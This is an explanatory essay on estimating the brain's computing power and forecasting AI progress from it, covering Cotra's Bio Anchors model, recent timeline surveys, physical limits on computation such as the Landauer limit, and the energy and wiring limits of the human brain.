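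None of the four methods finds the *minimum* computing needed. Carlsmith explains why with an analogy in a shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020). Someone who wants to build a brick bridge might study the only existing bridge across the river and conclude that 100,000 bricks would be enough, but she would not learn how few bricks a better design could use. Similarly, a successful estimate based on the brain shows that some amount of computing is enough, but the minimum could be far smaller.

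The figure also depends on how closely a computer has to match the brain. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 estimates for emulating a brain, which range from 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a network of firing neurons to 10²⁵ FLOP/s for a model that includes the cells' chemistry. Carlsmith's estimates are lower because he asks only how much computing power a system needs to do the same tasks.

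### From a number to a date

Running an AI model takes far less computing than training it. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a network that needs 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify an image took 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times as much. A forecast based only on the computing needed to run a brain-sized system therefore omits training, which takes most of the computing.

Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra tried to include it in her 2020 *Draft report on AI timelines*, usually called "Bio Anchors", short for biological anchors. She wanted to know when developers could afford to train transformative AI. She explained in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), that she meant AI that makes the economy grow ten times as fast, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25.

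Cotra began by using biology to guess how much training this would take. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* sets out her six guesses, or anchors. The simplest is the lifetime anchor, the computing that a brain does from birth to the age of 32. Thirty-two years is about a billion seconds, so a brain that does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s does about 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. Cotra didn't expect the methods of 2020 to learn as efficiently as a child, and her median for this anchor was about 10²⁸ FLOP. The largest is the evolution anchor, all the computing that animals' nervous systems have done since they first evolved. She put it at roughly 10⁴¹ FLOP, nearly all of it in nematode worms.

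Three more anchors start from a neural network that takes about as much computing to run as a brain does. They estimate the computing needed to train it from how that amount grows with a network's size. They differ in how long the network must act before anyone can tell whether it did well, which could be seconds or years. The last anchor uses the size of the human genome to set the number of adjustable values in the network.

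Cotra weighted each anchor and estimated when a developer could afford the computing it required. The date depended on how fast computing got cheaper, how much more companies would spend, and how fast better algorithms reduced the computing needed. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), the model gave a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

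In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) wrote that her 2020 median forecast for transformative AI was about 2050, and moved it to 2040 without a new estimate of the brain. Her main reason was that she now thought AI could be transformative if it automated most of the work of AI research, even if it could not yet do almost everything that remote workers do.

### How the forecasts fared

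GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, roughly a third of the lifetime figure of 10²⁴. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) uses Epoch AI data to put the growth in training compute since then at about 3.6-fold a year. If the largest training runs have grown at that rate, they passed 10²⁴ FLOP in about 2021 and reached about 6 × 10²⁶ in 2026, several hundred times what a brain does in 32 years.

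No AI in 2021 could do most of what an adult can do. A defender of the lifetime anchor could reply that the brain does more than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's preferred range, a lifetime of computing comes to 10²⁶ FLOP, which the largest training runs have probably also passed. At 10²¹ FLOP/s, it comes to 10³⁰ FLOP, which is still far off. The anchor could therefore still be right, but only if the brain does more computing than Carlsmith thinks likely.

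Cotra's adjusted figure of 10²⁸ FLOP is a fairer test, because it allows for inefficient methods. It should be compared with effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware. Astral Codex Ten estimates that effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year. Six years of growth at that rate would take GPT-3's training compute of 3 × 10²³ FLOP to about 5 × 10²⁹ in 2020 terms. Developers have therefore probably passed the adjusted lifetime anchor too, but the economy is not doubling every two and a half years.

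AI gained some abilities with much less computing power than the brain yardstick would suggest. By 2020 a network could sort images into 1,000 categories about as accurately as people, and running it ten times a second took 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith estimates that the visual cortex has 1 to 10 per cent of the brain's neurons, so its proportional share of the brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be at least 10¹³. The comparison favours the network, because the visual cortex does much besides sorting images and people cope better with altered ones. But these differences probably don't explain all of the thousandfold gap.

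Astral Codex Ten notes that by early 2026, AI could do most tasks that take people seconds but was still working its way through tasks that take hours. That counts against the anchor that assumes training with feedback every few seconds would be enough for transformative AI.

Cotra's overall forecast now looks too late to most people who follow the subject, but her comparison with the brain contributed little to the error. She expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. She and Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023, came close on spending and the price of computing, but they put algorithmic progress at about 30 per cent a year, whereas Epoch AI's data imply 200 per cent.

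Cotra based her estimate of how fast algorithms improve mainly on one study of image classifiers, which found that the computing needed for a fixed level of accuracy halved every 16 months. She then assumed a slower rate because she expected progress to be harder on a broad task than on a narrow benchmark. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements. Cotra had said that she spent less time on this input than on any other.

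The forecast date is very sensitive to the yearly growth rate. Astral Codex Ten puts the model's gap between GPT-3 and human-level AI at about twelve orders of magnitude. Closing that gap would take nearly 22 years at a steady 3.6-fold a year, but less than 12 at 10.7-fold. When John Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's version of the model in 2025, its forecast moved from 2043 to 2030.

The same arithmetic shows that the forecast date depends little on the estimate of the brain's computing power. If Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ were ten times too low, the date would shift by less than two years at the growth Cotra expected and by about one year at the growth that occurred. Astral Codex Ten reports that discarding every anchor except a brain-sized network that works on tasks lasting hours to days would hardly change the result, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out.

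Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and early writer on AI risk, had argued that the whole method was unsound, partly because a new approach to AI could make the calculations irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten sees no such shift up to early 2026 but credits him with expecting an earlier date than Cotra's. The blogger Nostalgebraist had complained that the elaborate model depended on one or two uncertain inputs. He was thinking mainly of the falling price of computing and mentioned algorithmic progress almost as an aside, though algorithmic progress turned out to be the input that mattered most.

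### Why passing the brain settles so little

A developer with as much computing power as a brain still needs software that uses it well. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce the brain's software, while developers have to produce theirs by training models on whatever data are available. A system trained with as much computation as a human brain performs in several hundred lifetimes could therefore still fail at things most adults can do.

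Having less computing power than a brain doesn't rule out matching human ability either. Deep Blue beat the world's best chess player with a thirtieth of the computing power that Moravec attributes to the brain. The mismatch is far greater in arithmetic. Moravec estimates that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁴ instructions a second, but that a person doing general-purpose calculation manages less than one.

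A commenter on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* gave a reason why a general system might also need less computing than the brain. An animal can't double its experience without living twice as long or taking in information twice as fast, so evolution may have favoured brains that use a lot of computing on each bit of experience. A developer can instead collect more data and train a smaller network on it. Another commenter objected that the larger network would still learn faster from anything new, and that this is the kind of intelligence that counts. The objection seems right if intelligence means learning efficiently, as Chollet defines it, but it is weaker if the question is what a system can do once trained.

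The method does not predict that AI will stop at the human level. In these models, computing keeps getting cheaper after AI systems exceed the brain's computing power, just as it did before. A developer who can afford one brain's worth of computing this year could afford about 13 times as much in two years and 600 times as much in five, if growth continued at 3.6-fold a year.

The method also gives no reason to think that 600 brains' worth of computing would make a system 600 times as capable as a person, or even somewhat more capable. Moravec and Cotra estimated when computing would reach certain levels, and their models have no term for ability beyond the human level. Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* defends Cotra's method as a way to put bounds on the date, which is a reasonable use for it. The method doesn't depend on whether the brain is close to the most efficient possible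 design, which is a separate dispute.

### What forecasters expect now

Some forecasters now base their estimates on measurements of AI instead of the brain. The AI Futures Project, a research group, predicts when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that its model uses METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute this will take. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the group moved its dates slightly earlier again later that year. These forecasts are volatile, as the same researchers had pushed their dates for AGI back during 2025, according to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026).

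A larger panel expects a broader milestone to take longer. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting events) conducted in April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

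The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median is 2047.

The 2050 date is conditional, so the unconditional forecast is later. Someone who held both of the median expert's views would give only a 40 per cent chance by 2050 and would not reach even odds until the late 2050s. The other 20 per cent covers slow progress, high running costs, a deliberate halt and disagreement about whether a system qualifies, as well as a human ceiling on AI, so it is not the probability of such a ceiling.

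The panel may be too cautious about the near term. Its experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. METR had measured a model at 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

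## How much computation physics allows

Moravec's and Cotra's models let computing grow well past the brain's level but don't address where physics would stop it. A computer needs energy to erase information and to work quickly, it can store only so much information in a given space, and its signals can't travel faster than light. These limits are far above what any existing brain or computer achieves, and people who expect AI to go well beyond humans often cite that gap. The strength of that argument depends on which limit they use, because some of the limits describe machines that nobody could build.

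### The energy cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that a computer must give off some heat whenever it erases information. When it resets a bit to 0 and keeps no record of the old value, two possible states of the memory become one. But the basic laws of motion never turn two different states of the world into the same state, so the difference between 0 and 1 must still exist outside the memory, in the random motion of nearby molecules, which is heat.

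The amount follows from the formula for entropy, S = k ln W, where W is the number of states a system could be in and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Resetting the bit halves W for the memory, so the memory's entropy falls by k ln 2. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. At temperature T, that takes heat of at least

E = kT ln 2

At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One joule is therefore enough to erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

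A computer with a supply of blank memory can fill it while giving off almost no heat, because writing on a blank bit erases nothing. This only seems to get around the limit, since the memory had to be blanked first. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) therefore applies the limit to machines that keep reusing their memory, and includes the preparation of fresh memory in their total energy use.

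The limit applies only to erasing information. Flipping a bit loses no information, since a second flip undoes the first, so it has no minimum energy requirement. In the 1950s John von Neumann wrongly guessed that the limit applied to every logical operation.

### Speed, memory and distance

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), Seth Lloyd asked how much computation physics would allow in a one-kilogram, one-litre machine, which he called the ultimate laptop.

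A computer's maximum speed depends on its energy. Under the Margolus–Levitin bound, a quantum system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E to change into a clearly distinguishable state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule seconds. Flipping a bit is such a change, so a computer can do at most 2E/πħ operations a second, or about 6 × 10³³ for each joule. The computer must have this energy available in its working parts, but doesn't use it up. Dividing the energy among more parts doesn't raise the total rate, because each part then has less energy and runs more slowly.

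If all the laptop's mass were available as energy, E = mc² would give it 9 × 10¹⁶ joules and a top speed of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Hans Bremermann had earlier proposed a similar limit, mc²/h, which gives about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second for a kilogram. Critics said he had misread the uncertainty principle, but the sounder limit of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ is only four times as high as his.

Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain was 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. One FLOP takes many elementary operations, but even at a million each, the ultimate laptop would be faster than a brain by more than 29 orders of magnitude.

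Physics also limits memory. Under the Bekenstein bound, a region of radius R containing energy E can hold at most 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits, which is about 10⁴² for a kilogram in a one-litre sphere. Only a black hole reaches the bound. Lloyd's estimate for the laptop is far lower, at 2 × 10³¹ bits, because he counted the states that hot radiation in that volume could have.

The speed of light limits how well the parts can work together. In the time a signal takes to cross the laptop, each bit could flip about ten billion times. Most of the machine would therefore have to work on separate pieces of a problem, and problems that must be solved step by step would gain much less from its speed.

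The ultimate laptop is a poor guide to what engineers could build. With all its mass turned into energy, it would run at nearly 600 million kelvin, and Lloyd compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. It would also have to correct errors by erasing them, which releases heat. Even at one error in ten billion operations, it would have to give off 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun does, through a surface of about a hundred square centimetres.

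Lloyd's more modest version uses ordinary matter and stores one bit on each atomic nucleus. It could do about 10⁴⁰ operations a second, but input and output would be very slow: reading 10²³ bits one after another at a trillion bits a second would take thousands of years. Existing chips are much further from the limits because they use vast numbers of electrons for each bit, which makes them reliable and possible to manufacture, and because nearly all their energy remains in the form of mass. Problems with wires and heat limit the speed of real chips long before quantum mechanics does.

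### What transistors can reach

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated the limit for CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all current chips. They added up the two main uses of energy in a FLOP, switching transistors and charging the wires between them:

energy per FLOP = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

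They gave each quantity a range. A switch needs at least 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules, or 10 to 350 times the Landauer limit, because a transistor has to hold its state reliably against random heat. Multiplying two 4-bit numbers takes 30 to 3,000 switches, depending on how much control circuitry the chip needs. They assumed the voltage in the wires could fall from about 0.7 volts to between 0.6 and 0.1 volts. Then they repeatedly drew random values from these ranges.

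The central estimate of the limit was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit FLOP/J, about 200 times the efficiency of Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of the time. That estimate is uncertain by about a factor of five either way, so the possible improvement ranges from about 40 to 1,000 times. The efficiency of graphics processors had been doubling every 2.7 years. At that rate, a 200-fold gain would take about 21 years from 2023.

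Chips are still moving towards this limit. In June 2026, IBM announced a manufacturing process that fits nearly twice as many transistors into the same area as its 2021 process and is up to 70 per cent more energy-efficient, according to *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* (Lee, 2026). Ten successive gains of 70 per cent would make chips about 200 times as energy-efficient.

The estimate may be generous, because it mostly counts the wires inside the arithmetic unit. In current hardware, a 16-bit FLOP takes about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while fetching a single bit from main memory takes about 5. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes more than 500 times as much energy as doing arithmetic with it. Chips compensate by using each fetched number many times, which works better for some programs than others. Genewein and colleagues expect data movement to become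 a bigger problem as AI models grow, since moving data between memory and processors, or between thousands of chips, can come to take longer than computing.

Energy also limits how cheap computing can get. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 and its electricity over five years at about $3,000. If chips became free and 200 times as efficient, a dollar would buy roughly 2,200 times as much computing as it did in 2023. Exceeding that would require cheaper electricity.

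All of this is about one kind of hardware. Ho and colleagues leave out optical and analog computers, chips that compute inside their memory, and computers that avoid erasing bits.

### Computing without erasing

An ordinary AND gate takes two bits and outputs 1 if both are 1 and 0 otherwise. When it outputs 0, the inputs could have been 00, 01 or 10, so the gate has lost information. A Toffoli gate takes three bits. It leaves the first two unchanged and flips the third if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the first two. Running the gate again restores all three original bits, so no information is lost.

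Charles Bennett proved in 1973 that a computer can do any computation reversibly. It keeps all the intermediate results, copies the answer, and then runs the process backward until its memory is blank again. Each step has no known minimum energy use, though a real machine would still need at least the Landauer energy to erase its errors.

Reversible logic could save energy in ordinary transistors too, long before the Landauer limit matters. *RENESIS* (2026), a paper on software for designing such circuits, explains that the charge in a transistor can return to the power supply only if the circuit can undo the step that put it there. Otherwise the chip wastes all the switching energy. To recover the charge, a chip must raise and lower its voltages gradually, which slows it roughly in proportion to the energy saved.

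Halving the speed of a reversible chip halves both the energy per operation and the number of operations per second, so power use falls to a quarter. Two of these slower chips do the original amount of work on half the power. In Ho and colleagues' example, a chip costs ten times as much as its electricity, so the buyer would spend $30,000 on a second chip to save $1,500. Slowing the chips would be worthwhile if they became much cheaper, or if a data centre could not buy more power.

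The London company Vaire Computing tested a reversible chip called Ice River in August 2025. It used about 30 per cent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Vaire's Michael Frank said it was the first physical chip to combine reversible logic with an on-chip power supply that recovers energy. *Chips mit recycelter Energie* (t3n, 2026) reported that by September 2026 the company had a promising component but needed more demonstrators.

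In *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, DeBenedictis (2026) counts about a dozen research programmes that have made reversible test chips. Many worked, but none led to anything on a commercial scale. He mainly blames the inductor, the coil that stores the returning energy. A reversible chip draws about as much current as an ordinary one, but it saves energy by recovering and reusing it, perhaps a billion times a second. Ordinary coils lose too much of that energy. Superconducting coils could lose less, and he calculates that a single layer of them would be enough for a control chip in a quantum computer, while Nvidia's B200, a more recent AI chip than the H100, would need hundreds of layers.

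Superconductors have to be very cold, and cooling them takes energy. Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, reports on a superconducting memory bit that can flip using about five times the minimum energy, but at -269°C, where the Landauer limit is about 70 times lower than at room temperature. Even a perfect refrigerator needs about 70 joules of work to move one joule of heat from that temperature to room temperature, which cancels the gain, and real refrigerators need far more.

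Before the Vaire chip, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank, January 22, 2020* (2020) reported that Frank thought the move to reversible computing might take decades even after researchers solved the fundamental problems. He also estimated that the field had received tens of millions of dollars over several decades, while ordinary computing had received trillions. Reversible computing's slow progress may therefore be partly due to a lack of funding. Still, a 30 per cent saving on a simple test chip is far smaller than the thousandfold or greater saving that would change how much computing AI could use.

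### Forethought's estimate, line by line

In March 2025 the research group Forethought combined several of these limits to estimate how far AI could progress. Its paper, *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, measures that progress in effective compute and sets aside regulation and other human constraints.

| Source of growth | Calculation | Orders of magnitude | Physics or judgement |
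|---|---|---|---|
| Chips of the present kind | 200 times today's efficiency of about 10¹³ FLOP/J | 2 | Engineering judgement |
| Chips at the Landauer limit | 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule, at 10 erasures per FLOP, gives 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/J | 6, including the 2 above | Physics, except for the 10 erasures |
| Energy on Earth | 100 times AI's share of electricity × 3,000 times as much energy from solar power | 5 | Mostly judgement |
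| All the Sun's energy | A further billionfold | 9 | Physics |
| Software | 5 to match human learning, plus 4 to 10 | 12 | Judgement |

The starting figure of 10¹³ FLOP/J is reasonable. The H100 does about 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit FLOP/J, and halving the precision cuts the energy used for arithmetic to about a quarter, so it could do nearly 6 × 10¹² FLOP/J at 8 bits.

For the Landauer line, Forethought reasons that an 8-bit FLOP takes in two 8-bit numbers and outputs one, so it erases at least 8 bits, which Forethought rounds up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. The exact gap is 6.5 orders of magnitude. But a computer that erased bits at exactly the Landauer limit would make too many errors. If reliable computing takes ten times as much energy, as the bottom of Ho and colleagues' range suggests, the gap shrinks to 5.5 orders of magnitude. Nobody knows how to build such a machine, because any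 gain beyond the first 2 orders of magnitude requires something better than current transistors. Reversible computers could in principle go past the limit.

The energy lines depend on how much people would be willing to do. AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity when Forethought wrote, and a hundredfold increase would raise that to between 10 and 30 per cent. Physics allows the 3,000-fold increase in solar power, but that would mean capturing roughly a third of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The Sun's total output is known with more certainty than any other number in the table, but capturing all of it would require a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun, which is a very remote engineering prospect.

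The software figure is the largest of those for Earth and the least certain, and it is the only one that starts from the human brain. Forethought compares the 10²⁴ FLOP of a human lifetime with the 10²⁹ FLOP it supposes GPT-6 would take to train. OpenAI had not yet released GPT-6, so Forethought extended the growth from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If each computation in GPT-6 were as useful as one in a brain, a person would learn with 5 orders of magnitude less computing. Forethought adds 4 to 10 more because people spend little time on focused study, much of what they learn from is poor material, and evolution is unlikely to have found the best learning algorithm. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

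The first part of this estimate now looks too high. The largest training runs of 2026 probably used less than 3 orders of magnitude more computation than a human brain does in a lifetime, and starting from that figure would lower the middle estimate to about 10. The comparison also assumes that the model and the person end up equally capable, which nobody can establish because their strengths are so different.

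In what it calls a rough research note, Forethought puts the totals at 12 orders of magnitude from software alone, 18 with better chips, 23 with all the energy available on Earth and 32 with the Sun's. The exact totals don't matter much for a human ceiling, because even the cautious ones leave a lot of room. At today's 10¹³ FLOP/J, a data centre with a gigawatt of power for its chips could in theory do 10²² FLOP/s, equal to ten million brains at Carlsmith's estimate. A shortage of computing power is therefore unlikely to hold AI at the human level.

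### How much capability the computing would buy

The main objection to arguing from physical limits is that more computing doesn't have to mean more capability. Part of this objection applies to the definition of effective compute. Researchers measure software improvements by how much less computing a new method needs to reach the same result as an old one. A gain of 12 orders of magnitude would thus mean that developers could train a system of a given ability with a trillionth of the computing. We can't infer from that gain how much more capable a system they would get if they used as much computing as before.

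Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, from 1.5-fold cheaper hardware, 2.5-fold more spending and 3-fold better algorithms. This growth produces only linear progress if each step up in capability needs ten times as much effective compute as the last, but exponential progress if capability grows in proportion to effective compute. They think either is possible, or something in between.

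Returns could shrink a lot without reaching zero. If each tenfold increase in effective compute removed 10 per cent of a model's remaining errors, the first increase would remove 10 of every 100 errors. After 23 increases, Forethought's total for Earth, about 9 of the original 100 would be left, and the last increase would have removed only one. For some purposes that last gain would hardly be worth having, but a system with about a tenth of the original errors can finish much longer tasks without a mistake.

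Diminishing returns are worst when a program searches every possibility. A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so each move further ahead multiplies the work by 30. With 23 orders of magnitude more computing, a program that checked every line of play could look about 15 moves further ahead, seven or eight by each player. Real chess programs do far better because they ignore most moves and judge positions without playing them out. Genewein and colleagues conclude that steady progress needs new ideas as well as more computing. They also note that methods that make a system efficient at first can limit how good it eventually gets, and that today's models gain only up to a point from more computing time on each question.

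Their main reply is that more computing power can also be used to run more copies of a system, which helps with work that can be split among them, even if individual systems stop improving near the human level. They estimate that the cost of running a fixed AI workload falls by a factor of at least four each year even without more investment. At that rate, a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost about a thousand dollars in ten years.

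Research also gets harder as a field advances, which is another reason to expect shrinking returns. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping chips improving at their historical pace now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. If AI systems could do the research, tenfold yearly growth in effective compute would multiply their number by 18 in a little over a year. But they would still have to wait for experiments to finish and for manufacturers to build the chips they designed.

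## What limits the brain, and how near it is to the physical limits

Human brains could in principle be larger or faster, but something made the drawbacks outweigh the benefits. If that obstacle comes from living cells or from having a body, it need not limit AI, but if it comes from computing itself, it will.

### What 20 watts pays for

The brain makes up about 2 per cent of an adult's weight but uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy, or roughly 20 watts. In infants the share is closer to half, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think?* (2025). Thinking hard adds only about 5 per cent, so the brain uses nearly as much energy at rest. A brain twice as large would need about 400 more kilocalories a day, roughly a sandwich. That is easy to get from a shop today, but for most of human evolution people would have had to find the extra food every day, including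 in bad years.

Energy also limits how much of the brain can be active. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, cites an estimate that if neurons fired more than 3.1 times a second on average, they would use more energy than the brain normally gets. No more than about 1 per cent of neurons can fire at once. Cooling is also limited, because the blood that carries away the brain's heat is already at body temperature when it arrives.

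Most of the energy goes to sending signals. *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex* (Levy and Calvert, 2021) estimates that computation in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, uses 0.1 watts and communication uses 3.5. Communication here means sending pulses along axons (the long fibres that carry a neuron's output) and releasing chemicals at synapses. *Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency* (2026) draws on the same energy budget and gives the cortex's grey matter 3.09 watts of usable power and the white matter 1.85. Communication therefore uses about 70 per cent of the combined power of the grey and white matter.

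### Delay, noise and wiring

A pulse travels along an axon by opening channels, tiny pores that let charged atoms through the cell's membrane. The channels need about a millisecond to recover, so a neuron can fire at most about 1,000 times a second. The fastest axons carry pulses at about 100 metres a second and the thinnest at about one, so a pulse takes between about 1 and 100 milliseconds to travel ten centimetres.

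Thicker axons carry signals faster but take up more room. In axons with a fatty insulating sheath, speed rises roughly in proportion to thickness. If a brain doubled in every dimension and kept its delays the same, each long axon would have to be twice as long and twice as thick, so it would fill eight times the space. The brain's volume would also be eight times larger, so it would have room for only as many long axons as before, to serve perhaps eight times as many neurons.

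Thinner axons would save room, but noise limits how thin they can be. Ion channels sometimes open at random, and in a very thin axon a single stray opening can set off a false pulse. Aldo Faisal, John White and Simon Laughlin calculated in 2005 that axons thinner than about 0.1 micrometres would produce too many false pulses to be useful, and the thinnest axons in real brains are about that thick. In *The influence of metabolic energy on neural computation*, Laughlin (2013) attributes the underlying problem to how little energy neurons run on for their size, which restricts both how much they can signal and how clearly.

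Larger brains devote a larger share of their space to wiring. If every neuron were linked to every other, doubling the neurons would quadruple the links. Brains avoid this by connecting each neuron to only a few thousand of the other 86 billion. Even so, mammals with twice as much grey matter tend to have well over twice as much white matter, the brain's long-distance cabling. Within the grey matter, axons and dendrites (the branches that receive signals) fill about 60 per cent of the space. That seems close to the best share for keeping local delays short, since thinner fibres would be slower and thicker ones would push the neurons further apart.

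Skull size limits intelligence less than people often suppose. Human heads have to fit through the birth canal, and babies are born with brains less than a third of their adult size. Some other animals have grown past this limit. An elephant has about 250 billion neurons, nearly three times as many as a person. A long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion in its neocortex (the largest part of the cortex), compared with about 20 billion in a human's. Neither animal does mathematics, so the number of neurons is a poor measure of what a brain can do, and a bigger skull would probably not have been enough to make our ancestors much cleverer.

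### Ten bits a second

People also act on information very slowly. In the game of Twenty Questions, a player thinks of something within a few seconds. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can distinguish 2²⁰, or about a million, possibilities, so the player's choice amounts to 20 bits of information in that time. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) collected measurements from nearly a century of research and found that most human behaviour runs at around 10 bits a second.

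They calculate the rate for typing from an expert's speed of 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which makes 10 bits a second. The rate for memorising is much the same. A shuffled deck of cards can be in 2²²⁶ orders, and a champion who memorised one in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits a second. The highest rates in the survey, for reading and recognising objects, are between 28 and 50 bits a second.

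The six million colour-sensitive cells in one eye can together transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second, roughly 100 million times as much as the person acts on. A single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits a second by itself, so Zheng and Meister reject the idea that neurons are too unreliable to do better. Much of the gap arises because people think about one thing at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, though a player who could examine thousands at once would have a large advantage.

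Nobody knows why thought works this way. Zheng and Meister discuss the suggestion that brains evolved to steer bodies. An animal is in one place and can go only one way at a time, so it had no need to follow several paths at once, and human thought may have inherited this limit. They expect that someone connected directly to a computer by a brain implant would still communicate at about 10 bits a second.

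*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that this rate counts only distinctions that change the outcome of the task, so pressing a key harder adds nothing. The rate also does not measure the quality of the outcome. A chess player who spends ten minutes choosing among 30 legal moves produces less than 5 bits, or under 0.01 bits a second, whether the player is a world champion or a beginner.

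The low rate does limit how much one person can learn. Someone who took in 10 bits a second for 100 years without sleeping would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. Machines have no such limit, and the organisers of StarCraft matches between people and programs have had to slow the programs down to a human rate of action.

### Which limits a computer shares

Most of these limits apply to a computer only in a weaker form, or not at all.

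| Limit on the brain | Where it comes from | What a computer faces |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 watts of food and cooling | Animals | The price of electricity and of removing heat |
| Head size at birth | Animals | Nothing similar |
| Pulses at up to 100 metres a second and 1,000 times a second | Neurons | The speed of light and the switching speed of its parts |
| False pulses in thin axons | Neurons | Random errors in very small parts |
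| Wiring that grows faster than the number of neurons | Any large network | The same problem |
| One train of thought at a time | Unknown, perhaps animal movement | No known equivalent |

Wiring is the clearest case of a limit that brains and chips share, since chips also spend far more energy on moving data than on arithmetic. That makes it a good starting point for arguing that the brain is close to a limit on all computers.

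### What 20 watts could buy

At the Landauer limit, the brain's 20 watts would pay for at most 6.7 × 10²¹ bit erasures a second, according to *Does a label survive the loop?* (2026). Pulses arrive at the brain's synapses between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ times a second by Carlsmith's estimate. Taking 10¹⁴ as a middle value gives

6.7 × 10²¹ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 6.7 × 10⁷

or about 70 million erasures for each arriving pulse. If a synapse needs to erase only one bit when a pulse arrives, the brain uses nearly eight orders of magnitude more energy than physics requires. Levy and Calvert also find a neuron's computation about 10⁸ times short of the best possible number of bits per joule.

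The brain can look very inefficient or close to the physical limit, depending on which of its activities count as necessary. Sandberg uses a model in which the brain loses about one bit of information each time a neuron fires. With 10¹¹ neurons firing once a second, the minimum power is less than a billionth of a watt, which puts the brain about 11 orders of magnitude from the limit. Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) started from a gap of more than 10⁸ but attributed 99.998 per cent of the energy use to communication within the neuron. They predicted that one part of the remainder works close to the physical limit.

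Direct measurements suggest that neural signalling uses far more energy than the physical minimum. In the blowfly's retina, sending one bit takes about 10⁴ molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel, across a chemical synapse and 10⁶ to 10⁷ by other routes, including pulses. At roughly 10⁻¹⁹ joules a molecule, that is between 300,000 and 300 million times the Landauer limit. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), the physicist likewise expected the machinery that moves a bit along an axon to be very far from the theoretical limit. He did not think biology was wasteful in general, and cited the ribosome, which builds proteins, as very efficient.

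### Cannell's case for an efficient brain

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and computer hardware on the forum LessWrong, argued in 2022 that comparisons like these use the wrong limit. He thinks the brain is within about a factor of ten of the best possible conventional computer of its size. A conventional computer, in his sense, loses the energy of its signals as heat, as brains and nearly all chips do.

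Cannell was arguing partly against Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had estimated that the brain was about six orders of magnitude less efficient than physics allows. If Yudkowsky is right, hardware could become about a million times more efficient after it matched the brain, and AI could improve very quickly with it. If Cannell is right, engineers will have made most of the possible gains by the time hardware matches the brain.

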